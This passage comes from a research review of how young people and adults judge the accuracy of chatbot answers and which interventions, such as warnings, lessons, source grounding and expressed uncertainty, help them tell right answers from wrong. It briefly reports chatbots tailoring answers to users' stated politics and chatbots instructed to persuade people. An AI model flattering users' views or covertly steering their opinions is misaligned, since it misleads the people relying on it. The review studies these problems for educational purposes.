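These joke chatbots don't explain the younger children's preference for confidence, which also appeared among chatbots meant for schoolwork. There, the 10-to-13-year-olds' average confidence setting was 2.69, against 2.13 for the oldest group. The children who built the joke chatbots could tell true from false, since they had to know the difference to make a chatbot reliably wrong. They were using "trustworthy" to mean "does its job". A child could therefore say in a survey that a chatbot is trustworthy without meaning that it is accurate.

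The youngest children's trust could also depend on whether the character behind a chatbot had behaved well. A teacher reported that one child couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story, because the character had eaten everyone's picnic.

The workshop may have wrongly taught children that better instructions are enough to correct a chatbot's errors. Its software secretly inserted errors when a child's instructions to the chatbot were unclear, and stopped when the instructions improved. One child added a rule to always double-check information and found that it "helped a lot", but such a rule can't give an ordinary chatbot facts it doesn't have.

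### How often do students check?

People may behave differently when nobody has asked them to rate anything. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 US undergraduates, 10,536 messages in all. Only seven students showed what the researchers call trust calibration, such as asking ChatGPT whether it was sure or rejecting an answer that didn't make sense. The words "are you sure" appeared in six messages.

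More than seven students probably checked answers, because the chat histories don't show whether someone opened a textbook or asked a friend. Students also corrected ChatGPT fairly often. In one exchange about chemical engineering, a student noticed that ChatGPT had left out the density and supplied the right equation. But correcting an answer seldom led students to doubt the system, and none asked about its version or whether it could search the web.

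One student asked ChatGPT for recent young-adult novels and got an invented title with a detailed synopsis. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as quiet distrust, but the student may equally have gone to a library to look for the book.

Students can also rely on a chatbot they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared right and wrong explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI because it was private and always available, and one called it "my only option" when stuck at 2 AM.

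Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students' habits were self-reported. But the French pupils did something similar. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT, and when pupils judged the suggestion bad, they still used it about three-quarters of the time.

If people use chatbots because they are convenient and private, warnings about accuracy may lower their trust without changing what they do. Privacy may matter even more for religious questions. A teenager who doubts the family's faith might ask a chatbot instead of a parent or a cleric to keep those doubts private, even if they don't much trust its answer.

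### What makes an answer seem right

People who can't check an answer directly have to judge it by other signs. Fluency is one of the least useful, because chatbots write well whether or not they are right. The 102 physics students rated the language of ChatGPT's flawed answers about as highly as that of the correct solution. Yet fluency seems to persuade people. Li told Stevens News that eloquent, confident replies make a chatbot appear competent. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research that attributes children's overtrust largely to the way chatbots present information. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, adults of all ages rated the same on-screen answers as more accurate when a synthetic voice also read them aloud.

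Steyvers and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how an explanation's length affects people's judgment. They asked 301 US adults to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, without looking it up. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, including history and politics. In one experiment, the explanations were long, short or about nine words, with the shortest giving only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

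The participants' median age was 34, so the result may not apply directly to teenagers. But even young children treat detail as a sign of knowledge. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) showed 225 children aged 4 to 11 videos of two puppets explaining made-up words. One puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which the children couldn't check. The children preferred to learn from the second puppet.

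That was a sensible choice, since the first puppet had nothing to teach them. In a second study, 159 children also judged the more informative speaker to be more knowledgeable across several kinds of contrast. But a more detailed statement can be wrong in more ways. A small error in the records would make an exact death toll wrong, while "thousands died in the massacre" could still be true. A chatbot that invents details about a massacre may therefore look better informed than one that admits how little the evidence shows.

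In the adult experiment, the model's stated confidence strongly affected people's judgments. They rated an answer as less likely to be right when the model wrote that it was not sure, and more likely when it wrote that it was sure. This helps only if chatbots sound sure when they are likely to be right, and their ordinary explanations don't convey this well. People who read those explanations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations left out.

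People also tended to be too confident in the models' multiple-choice answers. The choice of questions could explain part of this. The researchers included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, since people who can tell right answers from wrong ones should be able to do so on hard questions too.

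The graduate students interviewed by Pal and colleagues said citations would make them more willing to trust AI. But a link helps only if the user opens it and the page supports the claim. Counting links is no substitute for checking them, as GPT-5's poor ranking in the BBC news test showed.

Users also commonly check whether an answer fits what they already believe. In the statistics experiment, some learners saw no need to verify an answer that didn't conflict with their existing knowledge. This check works for people whose knowledge is sound, but not for beginners or anyone with a misconception. It is likely to be less reliable on contested questions, because chatbots adjust their answers to what users reveal about their politics. A user who mentions being conservative may get a more conservative answer and accept it without checking further because it makes sense to them, even though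 it agrees with them partly because of what they told the chatbot.

Checking a chatbot's answer with a parent, teacher or cleric works better for some questions than for others. An imam who knows Hanafi law can confirm whether the school permits crab, but a parent who agrees with a chatbot about who started a war may have learned it from the same partisan source. None of these experiments tested how much such agreement raises young people's trust in a chatbot. Bernard and colleagues note that when cues conflict, children usually give more weight to a person's record of accuracy than to familiarity, age or majority opinion. But children can judge that record only if they know some of the right answers. Otherwise, they may rely more on familiar adults and majority opinion, and could reject a correct answer because it contradicts someone they love.

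### Does trust earned on homework carry over?

People learn whom to trust partly by finding out who was right. A pupil who copies a wrong answer into their homework usually finds out when it is marked, but nobody marks the answer to a question about God or a civil war. A teenager could therefore come to trust a chatbot because it is good at algebra, and then believe its answers about a massacre without ever discovering a mistake.

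This argument depends on feedback improving people's judgement, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students struggled to tell whether ChatGPT's comments on computer programs were right unless the case was simple. Many of those who succeeded had run the code. In a second version of the puppet experiment, the more informative puppet made plainly false claims, and the children switched to the puppet whose statements were useless but true.

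However, people who see a chatbot make mistakes may start to doubt its right answers too. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT's errors to 26 middle-school girls who had trusted it too much, and the girls became disillusioned with what it could do. If they came to doubt every answer equally, they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example with 100 answers, a user who went from accepting 90% of all answers to accepting 50% would reject ten of the 20 wrong answers, but also 40 of the 80 right ones. The study's summary doesn't give acceptance rates, so the girls may have become more selective than that.

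Chinese middle-school students reacted differently in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025). Many blamed wrong answers on the way they had asked, and reworded the question. After several bad answers, they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind but didn't come to distrust the chatbot as a whole. The wording is sometimes at fault. In the French study, well-written suggested questions led to good answers 84% of the time, compared with 31% for poorly written ones. But rewording won't help if the chatbot lacks the facts, and a student who keeps trying may stop at the first answer that looks right.

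Users can get feedback on some contested questions, though on disputed facts and questions of faith they may never be corrected. Someone who relies on a wrong registration deadline may find out at the polling station, when it is too late. A reader can look up a verse, and a scholar can say what a school of law teaches. But unlike with homework, users usually have to seek out the correction themselves, and the statistics learners seldom caught errors even with a textbook, a search engine and a bonus.

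Feedback on these questions can also mislead. If a teenager repeats a chatbot's one-sided account of a war to friends who share its slant, they will say it is right. Their agreement could make the teenager more confident in the chatbot, even though it isn't evidence that the account was accurate.

Young people evidently don't apply one level of trust to everything, so the weakest part of the argument is the claim that trust carries over from one subject to another. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of AI in health management, adolescents trusted AI more for finding information and handling everyday routines than for arranging their lives. The 23 learners who built both a school chatbot and a hobby chatbot for Ozturk and colleagues gave the school chatbots higher transparency settings on average (2.52 against 2.20). Cohn and colleagues also cite a study in which college students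 in Slovakia and Russia were wary of historical information from AI. History has many contested questions, so their caution is relevant here, but it doesn't mean they could tell which answers were wrong.

On the other hand, the Chinese students kept their general trust despite repeated errors, and the American undergraduates rarely questioned ChatGPT as a system. Someone with a good overall impression of a chatbot might well give it the benefit of the doubt on a new subject. But both findings come mostly from schoolwork, so they don't show what happens when the subject changes to religion or politics.

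There is reason to worry even if trust doesn't carry over. Without feedback, a teenager who starts out neutral about a chatbot's answers on history still judges them by cues such as length and confidence, which are poor guides to accuracy even on questions with clear answers. Carry-over would make this worse because the teenager would accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers.

An experiment could test fairly directly whether pupils' trust in a chatbot carries over from mathematics to history or religion. Pupils would first judge a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers in mathematics and in history or religious education. Half of them would then use an accurate chatbot for mathematics for several weeks, with their work marked, before everyone judged a new set of answers in both subjects. If those pupils accepted more wrong answers about history or religion than the others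 did, trust would have carried over to a subject where it wasn't earned. The questions about history and religion would need checkable answers, such as what a treaty says or what a church teaches.

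## What helps users trust right answers and doubt wrong ones?

Making people trust chatbots less is fairly easy, but it helps only if most of the additional answers they reject are wrong. Many trials measure how often people reject wrong answers or how often they reject right ones, but not both.

### Warnings and short texts

A small randomised trial in Estonia measured whether pupils trusted ChatGPT's right answers and doubted its wrong ones (Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). The 36 final-year pupils were given eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

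| Group | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Full text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |

The full text lowered acceptance of right solutions by 18 points and of wrong ones by 7, but only the drop for right solutions was statistically significant. The trial had so few pupils that it could have missed a modest benefit. But pupils who took longer to decide rejected more solutions of both kinds, so extra thought seems to have made them more sceptical without making them more accurate. Puppart and Aru note that short texts reduced over-reliance in two earlier experiments, which used simulated AI systems instead of ChatGPT.

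Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested a plain call for scepticism. They gave people advice on classifying images from an AI system whose quality fell as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to Paderborn University's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*

General warnings could do the most harm to people who already doubt too much. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed about 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to solve quiz problems. In 14.6% of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in about 4% the student followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. The first figure may be higher only because ChatGPT made more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, but more scepticism would not have helped the students who ignored correct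 suggestions.

A warning about a specific danger has done better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that the answers may emphasise one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. The warning hardly changed people's trust in AI, so it doesn't seem to have made them distrust chatbots in general.

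The effect looks smaller in absolute terms, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, opinions moved by 8.4 points on average, but this varied so much between topics that "half" is only a rough guide. A warning might also make users learn less from a balanced answer, but the experiments couldn't test this because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade.

Motivation to be accurate doesn't by itself protect users from wrong answers either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult a chatbot that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right.

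### Lessons and practice

Longer lessons have had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots produce answers and why they fail, discussed faulty answers and practised improving their questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

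| Measure | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74% | 79% |
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59% | 28% |
| Average score for final answers | 11.4 out of 20 | 10.3 out of 20 |

The workshop pupils used fewer of the bad questions and almost as many of the good ones, which is the pattern a good remedy should produce, but the difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance. When judging the chatbot's answers, the pupils also distinguished more sharply between those to complete and incomplete questions, and this result was statistically significant.

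The evidence is still limited because which classes attended depended on school timetables, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts outside the chat, which matters most for contested questions. It may have worked better than the Estonian reading material because it gave pupils two hours of teaching and practice, while the Estonian pupils read for about four minutes.

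Pupils' own ratings of their knowledge about AI didn't predict how well they used the chatbot. Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their results with ChatGPT more than novices did. Asking pupils how much they learned could therefore make a failed course look successful.

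Lateral reading means leaving the page or chat to check a claim against independent sources. Before chatbots were common, Sam Wineburg and colleagues found that six lessons in lateral reading made American high-school students better at judging unfamiliar websites. A chatbot's answer has no author or publisher to look up, so students have to check its individual claims instead.

Few trials have tested lateral reading with chatbots. The closest is *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which covered three countries, including India and the United States. It compared no help, a fixed text, a list of links and a chatbot that guides people through checking a picture. As the title indicates, using the chatbot didn't always teach people how to check.

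One reason may be that people can get through a guided exercise without checking anything. In one conversation, the chatbot asked an American participant to describe a photo. The photo supposedly showed Amish Trump supporters in Pennsylvania in 2024, but it came from a 2020 parade in Ohio. The participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic," and the chatbot went on to its next question.

Users could also practise on a mixture of good and bad answers. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, Mahmoud (2026) proposes showing students output that is right, right for the wrong reason, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. Students would also need an independent way to find out which is which. The proposal is for teaching programmers, and Mahmoud doesn't report a trial of it.

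Mixing right and wrong answers matters because pupils who see only mistakes may learn to reject everything, as the disillusioned girls in the study by Solyst and colleagues may have done. If the mistakes are all obvious, pupils learn only to spot nonsense. A religious education class could use a genuine verse, an invented one, and a genuine verse attached to a ruling it doesn't support. The teacher would then count both the right answers pupils accepted and the wrong ones they caught.

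### Making good and bad answers look different

Developers can also make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, for example by having chatbots express uncertainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. This first-person phrase had a clearer effect than "It's not clear, but...".

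Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of a model's explanations matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. A chatbot that hedged every answer would only lower trust in all of them.

A chatbot that declines some questions can protect even users who believe every answer. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right but declines 15, ten of which it would have got wrong. A user who accepts every answer loses five right answers, but the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 12%. If the chatbot declined 15 questions at random, the user would lose about 12 right answers and three wrong ones, and the share would stay at about 20%. In the tests on Islamic law, refusals depended more on language and wording than on difficulty, so some chatbots may be closer to declining at random.

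Some of the best evidence supports restricting chatbots to a reliable source. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions about California's November 2024 ballot propositions from the state's official voter guide. They randomly assigned 1,463 voters to use either the chatbot or the guide itself while taking a quiz. The chatbot group did 18% better on in-depth questions and answered them 10% faster, but did no better on basic ones.

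The chatbot group was also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, although its overall confidence hardly changed. That is close to what calibrated trust requires. But when everyone took a similar quiz a week later without either tool, the groups scored about the same. The trial also had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of the initial benefit came from restricting the source.

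Good sources also help chatbots check claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models did poorly even with web search, but did better when given selected evidence. The test was strict because the models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and a model that confused two neighbouring ratings could still have told a true claim from an outright lie.

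A good source can also present several viewpoints. California's guide contains arguments for and against each proposition, with rebuttals, and BallotBot could draw on all of them. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested a similar chatbot in an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated it trustworthy and unbiased, and reported warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party.

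Neither experiment isolated the effect of showing several viewpoints. Seeing both sides should help users notice what a one-sided answer leaves out, but they could still believe a false statement from either side, and high trust ratings don't show that they would have noticed the error.

### Why links help less than they seem to

Showing sources can help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But in ordinary use, the cited page may not support the claim, and many users never open it.

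In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the AI summaries that appeared above Google's results for 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, so about one claim in nine was unsupported. Some of the claims that seemed unaddressed may have had support in text the researchers' software couldn't retrieve. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes combine several pages.

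A rate of 11% per claim is compatible with the *New York Times* study, where 37% to 56% of answers were unsupported, because longer answers have more chances to include an error, as voter guides do. Answers with four to seven claims would produce about that range.

A cited site's good reputation does little to show that it supports a claim, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. Links can also be one-sided even if each one supports its claim. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built fact-checking chatbots that searched only left-leaning or only right-leaning news sites, so a user who opened every link would still see only one side's coverage.

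Estimates of how often people open chatbots' links depend on the measure. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 markets say they often or always click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% use chatbots for news, so roughly two in five of these users say they click through often or always. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in Britain say they click on links.

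Actual clicks are probably rarer than people report. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports, from a leaked OpenAI file, that ChatGPT displayed links to one popular page 610,775 times and users clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69%. Most other pages had lower click rates. One answer can display many links, so the share of answers that people check may be higher. Better evidence comes from a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

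People who click links in chatbot answers are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Links therefore seem to help a minority of careful users, but for everyone else they may only make an answer look better supported.

### Do people learn more from a search engine?

Checking an answer often means searching the web, so some users might do better to start there. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with web search in randomised trials for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

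Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount. In a separate study with 1,711 people, the results were similar even when researchers told the chatbot to persuade users or agree with them. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that chatbots left people better informed.

But "as effectively" is slightly too strong. On the study's scale, doing research improved people's ability to separate true statements from false ones by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the range extends well beyond that in both directions. The trial found no sign that either tool was better, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

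The chatbots were 2024 models without web search, and the topics had been in the news for years. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) used the newer GPT-5 mini and also chose familiar debates, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Their 194 participants, about two-thirds of them in South Africa, listed arguments before and after doing research. Chatbot users added 2.8 new arguments on average and search users 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also scored almost the same on reasoning. People with strong opinions tended to reason less well whichever tool they used.

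Other studies are less favourable to chatbots. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people developed shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web search. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* compared chatbots with sources such as Google News, included a survey experiment with 922 people, and found that chatbots could widen gender gaps in political knowledge. A chatbot seems about as good a starting point as a search engine for a long-running debate, but there is less reason to assume this for recent news.

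### Matching the check to the question

The best way to check an answer depends on the kind of question. The table gives a routine based on the four kinds of question set out at the beginning. Nobody has tested the routine as a whole.

| Kind of question | Where to check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact, such as a voting rule | The official site for that election | The rule for the right place and year |
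| What a religious text or tradition teaches | A named edition of the text, then an authority within the named tradition | The exact wording, the surrounding verses and the tradition's interpretation |
| Disputed event | Several independent outlets, including one with no stake in the dispute | First-hand evidence, and whether the reports all rely on one source |
| Value question | The best case from each side, written by people who believe it | Which facts both sides accept and which values divide them |

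Many questions need more than one of these checks. In November 2024, for example, a Californian might have asked a chatbot, "Should I vote for Proposition 33, which brings in rent control?" The question wrongly assumes that the proposition would itself have imposed rent control, when it would have let cities and counties extend rent control to single-family homes and new buildings. The voter could check this quickly in the official voter guide, which covers each proposition in four or five pages. The chatbot's links may not lead to the guide, since States United found that 12.3% of the links in answers to election questions went to Wikipedia.

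The next part is a disputed factual claim. Opponents warned that the measure would discourage house building. The voter could check this by looking for research by people outside both campaigns and seeing whether it covers similar rules.

The last part is a value question. Even a voter who knew exactly how the measure would affect construction would have to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of people looking for a home. The guide helps here too, because each side makes its case in its own words. A voter can tell that a chatbot's summary is one-sided if it leaves out an argument that the supporters or opponents put first.

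If a user asks whether the Bible forbids tattoos, a chatbot will probably cite Leviticus 19:28. A user who searches the King James Version for "tattoo" will find nothing, because the verse reads "nor print any marks upon you". The New International Version does use the word, so checking the wrong translation could make a genuine quotation look invented. It also helps to read the rest of the chapter, which forbids trimming the edges of one's beard and wearing cloth made of two materials.

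What believers should do depends on their tradition as well as the verse, so the next step is to name the tradition. Orthodox Jewish law forbids tattoos. Most Christian churches don't consider this part of Leviticus binding, and many Coptic Christians in Egypt have a cross tattooed on their wrist. The answer "Yes, in Leviticus" would therefore mislead most Christians, even though it is a fair answer about the text.

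A chatbot might add the widespread myth that Jews with tattoos can't be buried in a Jewish cemetery, which a rabbi or Jewish burial society could correct. Whether the user should get a tattoo is a separate question that may depend on their faith, their family and their own preferences.

### Asking the chatbot to look again

Users can check an answer more quickly by asking the chatbot to re-examine it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that they should tell the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and give a summary. In his experience, the second answer is usually better, and asking for it is "almost always worth doing".

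This is plausible, because the request may prompt another search or make the chatbot compare sources it had only skimmed. But NPR's experiment didn't test it, so the support is one expert's experience. A proper test would count how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. If a second look corrects a quarter of the 20 wrong answers but makes one in 16 of the right answers wrong, the total is still 80.

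Sycophancy could cause that kind of loss. "Look at the evidence and sources again" is a safer request than "I think you're wrong", which reveals the answer the user wants. Even a neutral request can't help much if every search finds the same partisan pages. The second answer is most useful for finding sources that the user can then open. Caulfield now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his expertise, partly because they can find material in other languages. He recalled cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

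### Is it worth checking?

Having to check every answer could remove much of the benefit of using a chatbot. In the UK trial, people who used a chatbot spent about 18 minutes researching two topics, compared with 20 for those who used a search engine. One careful check could use up the two minutes they saved.

A chatbot can still save effort by explaining an unfamiliar term or identifying the verse that people are arguing about. Confirming a rule is usually easier than finding it without knowing its name. Users also need to check only the claims that would change what they do or believe.

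A rough calculation can help users decide whether to check an answer. In the ISD audit, 12% of English answers to voting questions were outdated or inaccurate. If a check takes two minutes and reliably catches such errors, it is worth doing if the user would give up more than about 17 minutes (2 ÷ 0.12) to avoid acting on a wrong answer. Losing a vote or making a wasted trip to a polling station easily meets that standard, while a wrong answer in a pub quiz probably doesn't.

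Deciding whether an answer is worth checking is harder for contested history or religion, where a mistake may lead someone to believe something false about a neighbour or to leave a faith. Reading the sources also has value beyond catching mistakes. The MIT Media Lab warns that tools that mainly give quick answers may improve people's immediate performance but weaken their own thinking abilities. Someone considering converting to a religion would presumably want to read some of its texts anyway. For a registration deadline, the official page may be as quick to open as the chatbot, in which case there is no need to ask the chatbot.
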